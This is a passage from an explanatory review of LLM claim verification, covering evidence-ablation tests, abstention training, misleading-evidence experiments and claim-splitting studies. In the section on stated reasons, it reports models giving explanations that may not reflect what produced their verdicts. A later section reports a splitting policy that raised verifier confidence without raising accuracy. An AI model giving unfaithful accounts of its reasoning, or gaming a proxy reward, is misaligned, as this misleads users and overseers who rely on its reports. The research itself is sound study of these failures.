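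If tone caused the gap, rewriting the entertainment stories as hard news should have narrowed it. Lai tried this with 50 stories. The share that DeepSeek called fake stayed at 10%, and GPT-5.2's share rose from 22% to 32%. Changes of this size could be noise, since DeepSeek changed its label on 94 of 249 articles when Lai repeated the question. But the results don't suggest that tone was the main cause.

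Lai also examined 85 errors by DeepSeek and GPT-5.2, along with the models' explanations. In 35 of them, the model treated a story about someone's private life as suspect because nobody could verify it. In 27, six of which were also among those 35, it treated the whole genre of entertainment journalism as unreliable, which is as superficial as judging a story by its tone.

### Evidence that doesn't settle the claim

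Calling a story fake because nobody can verify it confuses missing evidence with refutation. The verdict "not enough evidence" keeps the two apart. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5-mini write encyclopedia articles from memory and checked the claims against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims, refuted 1.2%, and left the other 30.5% unsettled. A two-label scheme that counted the unsettled claims as false would have made the model seem wrong almost a third of the time.

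A third label doesn't help if the system's arithmetic ignores it. Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar (2026), in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, used a natural language inference model to compare each claim with five sentences. For each sentence the model gave probabilities of support, contradiction and neutrality. The system added these up, weighted by relevance, to get $S_{\text{sup}}$ and $S_{\text{con}}$. It left out neutrality and calculated

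$$P_{\text{sup}} = \frac{S_{\text{sup}}}{S_{\text{sup}} + S_{\text{con}}}$$

The system calculated a score by dividing support by the sum of support and contradiction. It answered "supported" if the score was at least 0.52 and "contradicted" if it was at most 0.48. For one claim, neutrality made up 97% of the total, support about 1.65%, and contradiction about 1.35%. This gave a score of 0.55, so the system answered "supported".

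Of the 1,025 claims whose correct label was "not enough evidence", the system labelled 531 contradicted and 447 supported. The researchers left out neutrality for a sensible reason, to keep four irrelevant sentences from outweighing a decisive one. But they chose the method and the 0.52 threshold using claims that all had decisive labels, so never abstaining carried no penalty in that set.

Language models that saw the same sentences tended to be too cautious instead. Qwen3 8B answered "not enough evidence" for 289 of the 858 supported claims. A system can give this answer even when the evidence is complete. Pavlíček and colleagues examined 34 claims that one of their systems wrongly labelled as lacking evidence, and the prompt contained the complete evidence for 33 of them. The model abstained on 15 of those 33. On the other 18 it gave a decisive verdict, but the system's automatic checks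 overturned it.

Passages that share many words with a claim can cause the opposite error. Suppose the verifier finds an article that covers the supplement, blood pressure and the health ministry but gives no dates. The article is on topic, but it can't show whether the study led to the recommendation.

Qiu and colleagues tested whether models learn to recognise this kind of gap. They trained versions of DeBERTa, a small language model, on different examples of insufficient evidence, then tested them on 54 difficult cases where the evidence was related to the claim but didn't settle it. Human annotators had checked these cases.

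A version trained on empty placeholders scored perfectly on other placeholders but recognised none of the 54 cases. A version trained on unrelated passages recognised 21.6% and called 57.4% supported. It seems to have learned to abstain when a passage was off topic, which left it unprepared for passages on the right topic.

Qwen2.5-7B recognised 96.3% of the cases without fine-tuning, partly because it generally abstained too often. Fine-tuning on placeholders cut the rate to 1.1%. Fine-tuning on a mixture of all kinds gave 85.6%, and the model no longer abstained too often. A test that removes evidence should therefore leave the rest of the document in place, because a blank page is too easy to recognise.

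### Removing the evidence that a model cites

Deng and colleagues built such a test, called Fact-Ablated Evaluation. It is a form of evidence ablation, which means removing evidence step by step to see whether the verdict changes:

1. The verifier receives a claim and a set of sentences. It gives a verdict and cites the sentences that justify it.
2. The tester deletes the cited sentences and asks about the same claim again.
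3. The tester deletes whatever the verifier cites this time, and continues until there have been four rounds of removal.

To check whether a model's verdict depends on the evidence it cites, the tester deletes that evidence. Deng and colleagues used only claims originally labeled "supported" or "refuted". Without the decisive evidence, the right answer becomes "not enough evidence", but the scoring keeps the original label, so a good verifier's accuracy should fall to zero.

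Let $a_r$ be the accuracy after $r$ removals. The researchers calculate three scores, and higher is better for all of them:

$$\text{immediate sensitivity} = 1 - \frac{a_1}{a_0}$$
$$\text{end-state retention} = 1 - \frac{a_4}{a_0}$$
$$\text{ideal offset} = 1 - \frac{a_1 + a_2 + a_3 + a_4}{4}$$

"End-state retention" is a confusing name, since a high score means that the model retained little of its accuracy.

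In this example with invented numbers, two verifiers each check 100 claims. The table shows how many original labels they return in each round.

| Removals | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier A | 80 | 40 | 24 | 20 | 20 |
| Verifier B | 80 | 40 | 10 | 2 | 0 |

A and B both lose half of their accuracy immediately, so both have an immediate sensitivity of 0.50. B's accuracy then keeps falling, probably because it found other sentences that supported the same verdicts and abstained once those were gone. A's accuracy levels off at 20, so A probably judges about 20 of the claims without using the evidence. A's end-state retention is 0.75 and its ideal offset is 0.74, while B's are 1.00 and 0.87.

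Deng and colleagues tested five models on four datasets. FEVER and Climate-FEVER use Wikipedia as evidence, SciFact uses research abstracts, and Check-COVID uses scientific and medical sources. The table shows how much of its initial accuracy each model kept after one removal and after four, which is roughly the share of correct verdicts that stayed correct.

| Model | FEVER | Climate-FEVER | SciFact | Check-COVID |
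|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% → 22% | 25% → 3% | 37% → 1% | 34% → 3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 25% → 2% | 26% → 3% | 24% → 2% | 29% → 4% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 33% → 5% | 20% → 0% | 26% → 0% | 31% → 0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 40% → 17% | 45% → 18% | 38% → 3% | 47% → 7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% → 32% | 63% → 27% | 52% → 7% | 55% → 7% |

After one removal, the models kept between 20% and 63% of their accuracy. Some of the verdicts that stayed correct were probably justified. On FEVER, GPT-4o-mini initially cited only about 70% of the sentences that annotators had marked as evidence, which left many decisive sentences available in the next round. The figures after four removals are a better measure of how much a model relies on something other than evidence.

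Deng and colleagues report that accuracy levels off above zero, and conclude that off-the-shelf models rely more on memory than on evidence. Their results support a narrower conclusion. Only five of the 20 pairings kept more than 10% of their accuracy after four removals. All five used Wikipedia, which is well covered in training data, and four involved the two smallest models. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and none is the largest in its family, so current verifiers may do better.

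The test also can't distinguish a remembered fact from a guess based on the claim's wording, because a model can still use either when the evidence is removed. It rewards excessive caution as well. A program that always answered "not enough evidence" would have a perfect ideal offset, so readers need to consider initial accuracy alongside the scores. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, for example, did well on ablation but had an initial accuracy of only 48.6% on Climate-FEVER.

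To check whether memory was responsible, the researchers also examined the models' internal activity. As they removed evidence, Llama's internal state moved closer to the state it was in when it judged the claim from memory alone. Some movement is expected, because a prompt with less evidence is more like a prompt with none. But a version of Llama that they had trained to abstain moved less on three of the four datasets, which makes the memory explanation more convincing.

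### Training a model to abstain

That training method is called REAL, for Rigorous Evidence Ablation Learning. Ordinary fine-tuning shows a model claims together with their evidence, so the model never has to respond to missing evidence. REAL uses each claim twice. With the full set of sentences $S$, the model should give the correct label $l^*$ and cite the evidence $E^*$. With the evidence removed, it should answer "not enough evidence" (NEI) and cite nothing. The training penalty adds the two parts:

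$$L = -\log P(l^*, E^* \mid c, S) - \log P(\text{NEI}, \varnothing \mid c, S \setminus E^*)$$

Here $c$ is the claim, and $S \setminus E^*$ means the sentences that are left after removing the evidence.

This works only if all the decisive evidence is removed. Annotators usually mark enough sentences to justify a label, but not every sentence that would justify it. If a decisive sentence stays in, REAL trains the model to ignore it. REAL therefore uses three language models to find evidence independently and adds the sentences that most of them chose. Without this step, the model still abstained when it should, but it was worse at finding evidence, with an F1 score of 41 instead of 67 on Climate-FEVER.

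They trained Llama-3.1-8B on FEVER alone and compared it with the original model and with ordinary fine-tuning.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | FEVER accuracy | Kept after one removal | Climate-FEVER accuracy | Kept after one removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.1% | 56% | 69.4% | 63% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 96.2% | 89% | 84.5% | 96% |
| REAL | 95.7% | 1% | 74.9% | 4% |

REAL almost eliminated surviving verdicts, including on a dataset it hadn't trained on. Deng and colleagues write that this didn't reduce accuracy, which is true in comparison with the original model, but on Climate-FEVER REAL was almost ten points less accurate than ordinary fine-tuning. On the other three datasets, the two methods were within about a point of each other.

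The comparison is hard to interpret because the researchers excluded claims originally labeled "not enough evidence". The model with ordinary fine-tuning apparently never saw that answer in training, so it's no surprise that it rarely gave it. There was also no penalty for never abstaining, since every claim in the test had a decisive label. A fairer baseline would be trained on ordinary examples of all three labels.

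The exclusion also leaves a gap in the evidence for REAL. Its training examples keep the rest of the document, which is better than using placeholders. But nobody has shown that REAL abstains reliably when evidence is missing because a search returned the wrong documents, as often happens in practice.

### Reversing the evidence

A tester can also change the evidence, rather than remove it, so that it supports a different answer. *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (2026) does this with tables. One altered table lists Mont Blanc at 4,500 metres, below Monte Rosa at 4,634. A system that then answers that Monte Rosa is higher is using the table, while one that answers Mont Blanc is relying on its memory.

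In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to claims from fact-checking datasets, including PolitiFact and Snopes. They asked seven models about each claim several times without evidence, and counted a model as confident about a claim if it always gave the same verdict. They then supplied either accurate evidence or a version that GPT-4o had altered to mislead.

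When a model was confident and right, misleading evidence often changed its verdict. DeepSeek-V3 kept the right verdict in 72% of these cases, GPT-4o-mini in 40% and Llama3-8B in 30%. Sun and colleagues count keeping the verdict as a success because the evidence was false, but under the ablation test it would be a failure because the verdict didn't change with the evidence.

The right standard depends on the question. If a user asks whether a document supports a claim, the verifier should judge the claim by the document, even when the document is wrong. If the user asks whether the claim is true, a contradiction with a well-established fact is good reason to doubt the document. Many systems don't specify which question they answer.

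Models often failed to correct their verdicts when given accurate evidence, which is a fault by either standard. When a model was confident but wrong, accurate evidence corrected its verdict only 25% to 44% of the time, depending on the model.

Newer reasoning models also struggle to decide when to trust a passage, and telling them to verify evidently doesn't guarantee better checking. *FutureBench* (2026) compares a baseline prompt with one that tells the model to verify. Under the baseline prompt, GPT-5.1 answered 958 questions correctly both with a true passage and with a false one. When told to verify, it got 186 of these wrong with both passages, adopting the false passage's answer and declining to answer when the passage was true. The smaller o4-mini did the same on 195 of 877 questions.

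### When relying on memory is a fault

The main objection to these tests is that a correct verdict from memory may be what the user needs, and memory can be very accurate. In *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026), GPT-4.1 judged claims with no evidence and averaged 84.0 out of a possible 100 across nine datasets, with 99.5 on statements about cities but only 62.8 on a multilingual collection. Memory can also protect a system against bad search results, as it did for DeepSeek-V3.

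For a stable and well-known fact, then, a verdict from memory does little harm if the system presents it as one. It becomes a fault in several situations:

- **The event is new.** The model can't remember what happened after its training ended, so it can only guess from similar events. Claims newer than the training cutoff are a direct test of this.
- **The fact has changed,** as when the ministry withdraws its recommendation.
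- **The cited source did no work,** as in the Queen example.
- **The model remembers somebody else's verdict.** It may know that PolitiFact rated a claim false. That helps with an old claim but doesn't show that the model could check a new one.

The evidence given to a system can also contain the fact-checker's published verdict, which the system could copy without comparing the claim with any facts. To prevent this, Sahitaj, Kolanowski and colleagues (2026), in *From Articles to Premises*, removed sentences that stated the verdict when they turned 13,106 PolitiFact articles into a collection of evidence.

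A system can keep the benefit of the model's memory by reporting two verdicts, one based only on the evidence and one that also uses memory. If they differ, the user knows that the documents alone don't justify the second verdict.

### Whether the stated reasons moved the verdict

A model's explanation may not show whether it relied on evidence or memory, because an explanation can be correct without being faithful, that is, without reflecting what produced the verdict. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) also describes the reverse case, in which reasoning contains a factual error but is still a faithful record of how the model reached its answer.

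Several findings suggest that a model's explanation may not show what determined its verdict. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier work in which features of the prompt influenced models' answers, though the explanations never mentioned them. *FaithLens* (2025), on checking text against documents, reports that asking models to explain before answering had little or no effect on their scores. If so, writing the explanation did little to determine the answer. In the Labor Day example, the model concluded "refuted" in its reasoning but gave "supported" as its verdict.

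Testers can change a model's stated reasoning to see whether its answer depends on it. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' written reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it. If a serious mistake doesn't change the answer, the model probably wasn't relying on that step. Deleting cited sentences similarly tests whether the verdict depends on the evidence.

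Counting citations is much less informative. Sahitaj and colleagues measured what share of the evidence in the prompt each model cited in its justification. In one setup, Llama-3.3-70B cited 93% of it. When a model cites nearly all the evidence, a reader can't tell from the citations which facts decided the verdict.

The same doubt applies to the reasons GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek gave for calling real entertainment stories fake. The genre may have led to these verdicts, as the explanations suggest, or the models may have responded to something else and generated a plausible reason. Lai's comparison of error rates shows that both models treated the two kinds of news differently, but not why.

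## Splitting a claim into parts

Splitting a claim into sub-claims could reduce both failures. It makes superficial verification harder because the system has to check every detail. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) gives the example of a one-sentence summary of an interview about airlines. According to the summary, some airlines argue that weather and labour problems are beyond their control, but experts disagree. In the interview, the expert disagreed only about labour. A verifier could easily miss the error when reading the whole sentence, since most of it is right. The error is easier to see after splitting because one of the four sub-claims is that experts disagree about the weather.

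Splitting can also rule out one kind of contradiction, which occurred when Llama2-7B accepted two facts joined by "and" although it had rejected one of them on its own. A system can't contradict itself this way if it judges only the sub-claims and supports the whole claim exactly when it supports all of them.

Neither benefit is certain. A verifier can judge a short claim such as "the ministry recommends the supplement" from memory at least as easily as a long one. The guarantee of consistency is useful only if the claim means no more than its parts joined by "and", but a claim containing "so" also means that one part follows from another.

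### Three ways to split

Most splitting methods prompt a language model to produce a particular kind of part. FActScore (Min et al., 2023), developed to assess biographies written by language models, breaks text into atomic facts, each containing one piece of information. VeriScore (Song et al., 2024), a variant of FActScore, extracts only verifiable claims and uses the surrounding sentences to make each claim understandable on its own. ClaimDecomp (Chen et al., 2022) turns a claim into yes-or-no questions, including questions about what the claim only implies.

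The table shows what each method might produce for the supplement claim. The lists are invented.

| Method | Parts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic facts (FActScore) | There was a study in 2021. The study had 40 participants. The study found that the supplement lowers blood pressure. The health ministry recommends the supplement. | All true |
| Verifiable claims (VeriScore) | A 2021 study of 40 people found that the supplement lowers blood pressure. The health ministry recommends the supplement. | All true |
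| Yes-or-no questions (ClaimDecomp) | Did a 2021 study of 40 people find that the supplement lowers blood pressure? Does the health ministry recommend the supplement? | Yes to both |

With any of these lists, even if the verifier checks every part correctly, the system still marks a false claim as supported. The lists leave out the "so" because it connects two facts and can't stand alone as one.

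A splitter could preserve the link by adding the part "The ministry recommends the supplement because of the 2021 study." But this part isn't atomic, since it mentions the study, the recommendation and the link between them. The more strictly a prompt limits each part to one fact, the more likely the splitter is to drop the link.

Asking about what the claim implies can also expose the error. The question "Did the ministry start recommending the supplement after the study came out?" would do so, but the splitter has to generate it even though the claim doesn't mention when the recommendation began.

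### Checking claims whole and in parts

Hu, Long and Wang (2025), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, made a detailed comparison of checking texts whole and checking them in parts. They used four datasets:

- WiCE, with 382 claims from Wikipedia, averaging 34 tokens;
- ClaimDecomp, with 400 political claims from PolitiFact, averaging 36 tokens;
- FELM, with 184 ChatGPT answers to general-knowledge questions, averaging 67 tokens;
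- BingChat, with 396 answers from Microsoft's chatbot, averaging 352 tokens.

GPT-4o-mini split the texts using the prompts from FActScore, VeriScore or the WiCE paper. The system then searched for evidence for each part, on Wikipedia for WiCE and on Google for the rest. Three verifiers compared the parts with the evidence: AlignScore (an older specialised model), a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck, and GPT-4o-mini. The only labels were supported and unsupported.

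The table gives the balanced accuracy, in percent. A verifier that guessed would score 50.

| Dataset and verifier | Whole | VeriScore | WiCE method | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE, AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| WiCE, MiniCheck | 80.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 71.1 |
| ClaimDecomp, AlignScore | 51.4 | 53.9 | 55.2 | 56.5 |
| ClaimDecomp, MiniCheck | 59.5 | 59.3 | 59.2 | 56.7 |
| ClaimDecomp, GPT-4o-mini | 58.4 | 59.4 | 58.2 | 58.1 |
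| FELM, AlignScore | 50.9 | 56.1 | 51.0 | 54.5 |
| FELM, MiniCheck | 56.8 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| FELM, GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 64.4 | 57.9 |
| BingChat, AlignScore | 50.2 | 51.8 | 54.6 | 53.0 |
| BingChat, MiniCheck | 52.2 | 56.9 | 50.5 | 50.7 |
| BingChat, GPT-4o-mini | 54.6 | 54.2 | 55.9 | 49.6 |

Splitting raised the score in 17 of the 33 comparisons and lowered it in 16. Results varied widely by verifier. Splitting improved AlignScore's score in 11 of 12 comparisons, MiniCheck's in 3 of 12 and GPT-4o-mini's in 3 of 9. Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting generally helps weak verifiers and tends to harm strong ones.

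The numbers fit that conclusion, but splitting helped only a little. AlignScore performed close to chance on whole texts, and its best score after splitting was 56.9. On WiCE, switching from AlignScore to MiniCheck without splitting the claims raised the score by about 25 points, while the best splitting method added about two. Many of the other differences are also too small to trust, especially on FELM, which has 184 answers.

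The large losses came mainly from rejecting true texts. Each extra part gives the verifier another chance to make this mistake. MiniCheck recognised 73% of the supported WiCE claims when given them whole, but 53% after FActScore split them. On BingChat, FActScore split each answer into 58 parts on average, and the share of supported answers that GPT-4o-mini recognised fell from 84% to 17%.

Hu and colleagues also report a significant rise in MiniCheck's F1 score on FELM, from 48.1 to between 67.5 and 68.1 depending on the splitter. This isn't good evidence for splitting. The published precision and recall imply that 99 of the 184 answers were supported, so a program that called every answer supported would have an F1 score of about 70.

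### How splits go wrong

To find out why splitting caused errors, Hu and colleagues read cases where the system was right about the whole text but wrong after splitting it. They sorted the errors into four types.

*Omission* means that the split leaves out a core claim, a detail or a logical relation. One text said France cancelled the visas of 183 Pakistanis because Imran Khan had criticized President Macron. The split kept the cancelled visas and the accompanying deportations but dropped the criticism, the alleged cause. This is the supplement problem in a real dataset. In another case, a claim that other countries had proved the US drug regulator wrong about hydroxychloroquine was split into parts that included "Other countries have proved something."

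*Ambiguity* means that a part is unclear by itself. For example, someone searching for evidence about the claim "The bacterium was discovered in 1882" would need to know that the bacterium is the one that causes tuberculosis.

*Over-decomposition* means the list contains redundant or trivial parts. For example, one split of a chatbot's answer about a Russian fighter jet listed "I am an AI language model" as its first part.

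*Alteration* means that the parts no longer have the same meaning as the original claim. In one example, the text claimed that Ferdinand Marcos and José Rizal founded the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. The splitter corrected the claim instead of splitting it, producing four statements that the men did not found these institutions. A verifier would then have marked those statements as supported.

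Splitting a true claim can also produce a false one. North America, Europe and Asia together surround the Arctic Ocean, but one split that Hu and colleagues discuss includes the separate claim that Europe surrounds it.

The researchers used GPT-4o to label the errors in all four datasets, and its labels agreed with human judgments on 83% of a sample of 100. FActScore over-split far more often than VeriScore, which left out more context. There seems to be no safe default, because prompting for smaller facts produces clutter, while prompting only for verifiable facts may leave out a relation that is hard to verify.

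Hu and colleagues then had a model review each list for these errors and rewrite it. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, this raised scores for all six combinations of dataset and splitter they tested. With FActScore splitting, the score rose from 57.9 to 67.0 on FELM and from 49.9 to 56.7 on BingChat.

Most of this improvement only recovered the points lost by splitting. GPT-4o-mini had scored 65.3 on whole FELM answers and 54.6 on whole BingChat answers, and splitting plus review beat each score by about two points. The reviewer could return a text whole if it decided that splitting wasn't needed, so some of the recovery may have come from undoing splits rather than improving them. The researchers don't separate the two effects.

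The prompt's sample correction for the French visa claim puts the cause back into both parts: France cancelled the visas because of Khan's criticism, and France deported people because of Khan's criticism. Each part is again a compound claim. *CREDENCE* (2026) treats new compound claims like these as a hazard of letting a model repair its own splits. To check a causal claim, however, the verifier needs the cause and effect together in one part.

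### Easier parts and added noise

Hu and colleagues explain the mixed results as a trade-off. Let $A(k)$ be the verifier's accuracy on a text of complexity $k$, and let $k_o$ and $k_d$ be the complexity of the original text and of its parts. Searching for evidence for the whole text introduces an error with probability $e_r$. After splitting, there is a probability $E_d$ of a splitting error and a probability $E_r$ of an error from all the separate searches. They model the two accuracies as

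$$A_{\text{whole}} = A(k_o)(1 - e_r)$$
$$A_{\text{split}} = A(k_d)(1 - E_d)(1 - E_r)$$

Splitting helps when the parts are easier to verify by enough to offset the errors it adds. As an invented example, suppose $e_r$ is 0.05 and the two kinds of error after splitting leave 85% of verdicts unharmed. If a weak verifier is 60% accurate on whole texts and 80% accurate on parts, splitting raises its overall accuracy from 0.57 to 0.68. For a strong verifier that is 85% accurate on whole texts and 90% on parts, overall accuracy falls from 0.81 to 0.77.

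The model is reasonable but rough. The researchers didn't measure the error probabilities, so they couldn't use it to predict any of their results. Instead, they tested its main implication, that splitting should help more with longer texts.

In their first test, the researchers lengthened the WiCE claims by adding the sentences that come before them in Wikipedia. MiniCheck's score without splitting fell from 80.0 to 55.5, and splitting now helped, but only by 0.1 to 1.0 points. Some of the labels are probably wrong, because the researchers kept the original ones even though an added sentence might lack support. When they shortened the FELM answers, splitting lowered balanced accuracy by one to three points.

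A third, more convincing test used 3,000 texts of one to nine sentences, made by combining sentences from BingChat answers. GPT-4o had to split each text into an exact number of parts. The table gives some of the F1 scores.

| Number of parts | One sentence | Five sentences | Nine sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (not split) | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
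| 9 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.62 |

Single sentences did best when they were not split. Five-sentence texts did best when split into three parts, and nine-sentence texts when split into six. For longer texts, Hu and colleagues suggest using fewer parts than there are sentences. FActScore far exceeds that, splitting each WiCE claim into about four parts.

### Evidence for and against splitting from other studies

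Earlier results differed in ways that fit this trade-off. Hu and colleagues note that the WiCE paper reported gains from splitting with an older natural language inference model. Tang and colleagues used the same dataset and splitting method with different verifiers and found no consistent benefit. FELM found that splitting made ChatGPT a more accurate verifier and GPT-4 a less accurate one.

MiniCheck's training may explain why it doesn't need claims to be split. Tang and colleagues used GPT-4 to write documents in which each fact in a claim depends on two sentences, then made versions with one of those sentences missing. A model can label these correctly only if it detects that a single fact has lost its support. MiniCheck therefore learned to check every fact in a sentence without a separate list. Skipping the split also saves a lot of computation, because a FActScore biography of 110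 to 150 words contains 26 to 41 atomic facts, and checking each against five documents takes 130 to 205 comparisons.

Numerical claims have produced conflicting results. *Think Right, Not More* (Chungkham, V and colleagues, 2025) used yes-or-no sub-questions because earlier work, including the study that introduced the QuanTemp dataset of numerical claims, had found that they performed better. It combined these questions with extra reasoning by having Llama-3.1-8B write ten separate lines of reasoning for each QuanTemp claim. The system then took either the majority verdict or the verdict from the line that a second model picked as most promising.

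| Method | Macro-F1 without sub-questions | Macro-F1 with sub-questions |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 46.2 | 46.4 |
| Best line, chosen by a trained model | 53.2 | 51.8 |

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each verdict, here true, false and conflicting. With the better method, nearly all the loss was on "conflicting" claims, whose F1 score fell from 40.3 to 35.2.

Chungkham and colleagues blame "reasoning drift", in which a model abandons a correct line of reasoning because it misreads or overanalyses a detail. For example, one claim was that money sent home by Kenyans abroad had passed 400 billion shillings in 2021. One source confirmed the figure and another gave the equivalent in US dollars, but the model treated the two numbers as conflicting. The researchers found drift in about 34% of 100 sampled claims and report that some sub-questions increased it by directing attention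 to side issues.

They also suggest that splitting is redundant because ten attempts already cover the different aspects of a claim. Both explanations are plausible, but neither has been tested separately, and a drop of 1.5 points is small.

Splitting can still be very useful with a cheap verifier. *PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether comments in peer reviews misstated the papers under review. GPT-5.5 rewrote each comment as one to six explicit statements without seeing the paper, and a cheap model called Jev compared each statement with the paper. The study measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen mistaken comment is scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing would give 50%.

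On reviews of language-processing papers, Jev scored 49.9% on whole comments and 63.0% on split ones. GPT-5.5 scored 63.2% on whole comments at about twice the cost, and it did no better than Jev when it checked the split statements. MiniCheck got worse with splitting because it rejected many correct statements, as it had on WiCE.

Splitting is unusually well suited to these review comments because they often imply claims without stating them. For example, "Did the authors test other models?" implies that the paper didn't test any others. Even so, the splitter often distorted what reviewers meant. Three annotators examined a sample of failures and attributed 58% of the false alarms on language-processing reviews to splitting. Typically, the faulty statement added to what the reviewer had said, redirected it or made it vaguer.

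Work on question answering suggests that the best models benefit less from splitting. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) reports that splitting greatly improves accuracy for models of up to about 70 billion parameters, but helps frontier models little or even makes them less accurate. The proposed explanation is that frontier models already carry out the intermediate steps without being told to.

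*DecomposeRL* (Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro, 2026) compared several prompts on Qwen2.5 models of different sizes and found the opposite pattern. The best prompt asked for a verdict on the whole claim for the models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, but split the claim for those with 14 and 32 billion. This is likely because the same model both split and verified the claim, and small models split badly. Hu and colleagues instead kept the same splitter and changed the verifier. Splitting therefore seems most promising when a capable model splits and a weaker one verifies. Whether it helps also depends on the evidence. According to *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting helps when each part has its own evidence and can be useless or harmful otherwise.

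### Learning how to split

A fixed prompt produces parts of about the same size for every verifier. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, found that verifiers differ in the size they handle best. They define the atomicity of a claim as

$$\text{atomicity} = \log_2(\text{number of facts})$$

so a claim with one fact has atomicity 0, and one with four facts has atomicity 2. When given retrieved evidence, Llama-3-8B was most confident about claims with one fact, while a fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter T5 model was most confident about claims with four.

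They therefore trained a policy, meaning a small model that chooses an action, to decide whether to split each claim in two or leave it alone. Training used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn a reward. The reward was the change in the verifier's confidence:

$$r = \text{average confidence in the new parts} - \text{confidence in the claim before splitting}$$

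Confidence is again the gap between the probabilities of "true" and "false". If it is 0.2 for the whole claim and averages 0.6 for the two halves, the reward is 0.4.

The policy raised confidence but did not reliably raise accuracy. Lu and colleagues tested it on claims of two and four facts from two chatbots, with three ways of prompting the verifier. On claims from PerplexityAI, the policy was more accurate than all four fixed prompts in all six settings. On claims from ChatGPT, it was the least accurate in five of six. For four-fact ChatGPT claims checked against retrieved evidence, its accuracy was 0.65, while the fixed prompts scored between 0.81 and 0.89. Lu and colleagues describe the effect on ChatGPT claims as a negligible improvement, which greatly overstates the result, though they acknowledge that the policy can optimise confidence without improving accuracy.

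Rewarding confidence is risky in fact-checking because the policy can increase its reward by dropping a relation that is hard to verify. A verifier might have low confidence when judging whether the ministry acted because of the study, but high confidence that the study exists and that the ministry recommends the supplement. Dropping the "so" that links these two facts would then increase the reward. Two of the three prompting methods also gave the verifier no evidence, so in those settings the policy learned to produce parts that the verifier could judge confidently from memory.

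Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, try to prevent splitting from losing the relations between parts of a claim. Their splitter, based on Llama-3.1-8B, finds the part of a sentence that evidence can check, rewrites it to make sense alone, identifies any causal, temporal or other relations, and then writes the sub-claims. They first trained it on examples from a much larger Llama model, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct formatting, sub-claims that led MiniCheck to the right verdict, and sub-claims that met a checklist of quality criteria.

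The trained splitter averaged 71.4% balanced accuracy over six test settings, compared with 68.5% for the same model before training, 69.6% for VeriScore and 64.3% for FActScore. It also produced about 8 parts per text, while FActScore produced 23.

When Magomere and colleagues trained the original model without the checklist, using only the format and verifier rewards, it made fewer and coarser parts. Its F1 score rose from 67.5 to 72.7 on the kind of text used in training but fell from 68.6 to 64.9 on FELM. A splitter that fits one verifier on one kind of text may therefore be a poor choice for another.

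The main comparison doesn't include unsplit texts, so it doesn't test whether the trained splitter is better than no splitting. With the trained splitter, MiniCheck scored 56.4% on FELM, while Hu and colleagues got 56.8% from MiniCheck without splitting in a similar setup.

Roy Dipta and colleagues compared splitting claims with judging them whole. Their model, a trained version of Qwen2.5-7B, asks questions about a claim, answers them from a document and gives a verdict. Its balanced accuracy averaged 86.3% over nine datasets. The original Qwen2.5-7B scored 83.7% when it judged each claim whole, and eight earlier splitting methods using that model all scored lower, between 75.2% and 81.9%.

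Part of the training reward depends on whether each question was necessary. A separate judge model reads the answers and predicts the verdict, once with all of them and once with the answer in question removed:

| Verdict with all answers | Verdict without this answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 1 |
| Right | Right | 0.5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | −1 |

For the supplement claim, a question about when the recommendation began would earn a reward of 1, because without its answer the judge would probably support the claim. A question about the number of participants would earn 0.5. This reward is a better incentive than confidence because it favors the question that exposes the false "so" in the claim. Without this reward, the model scored 0.1 points lower on the nine datasets and 4.8 points lower on two others that were unlike its training data.

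The 2.6-point gain over the original model can't be credited to splitting alone, because the trained model learned from about 5,500 labelled claims and the original did not. A fairer baseline would be the same model trained on the same claims to judge them whole.

### When to split, and how finely

It makes sense to test the chosen verifier on whole claims first, because many published splitting methods would do worse than that baseline. Splitting is most likely to help with texts of several sentences, with a cheap verifier paired with a strong splitter, and with claims that make their assertions indirectly through questions or hints. When a strong verifier checks single sentences, accuracy alone is rarely a good reason to split them.

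Splitting a long answer into parts can be useful even if it doesn't improve accuracy. A reader may need to know which part is false, and a list of checked parts can show this.

If splitting helps, the parts should be as large as the verifier can reliably handle. A sensible starting point for longer texts is to use fewer parts than sentences. A number should stay with whatever it measures, and a cause with its effect, even if the part then contains two or three facts. Developers can test a few sizes on labelled claims and measure how often the system rejects true ones. If that rate rises as the parts get smaller, the splitting is too fine.

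Lost meaning is harder to detect, because a system can give a confident verdict on an incomplete list of parts. *CREDENCE* notes that researchers usually evaluate splitters by how many words their parts share with reference parts, but a list that omits only "so" would still score well.

A better test is logical. If the original claim is $S$ and the parts are $c_1, \ldots, c_n$, a faithful split satisfies two conditions:

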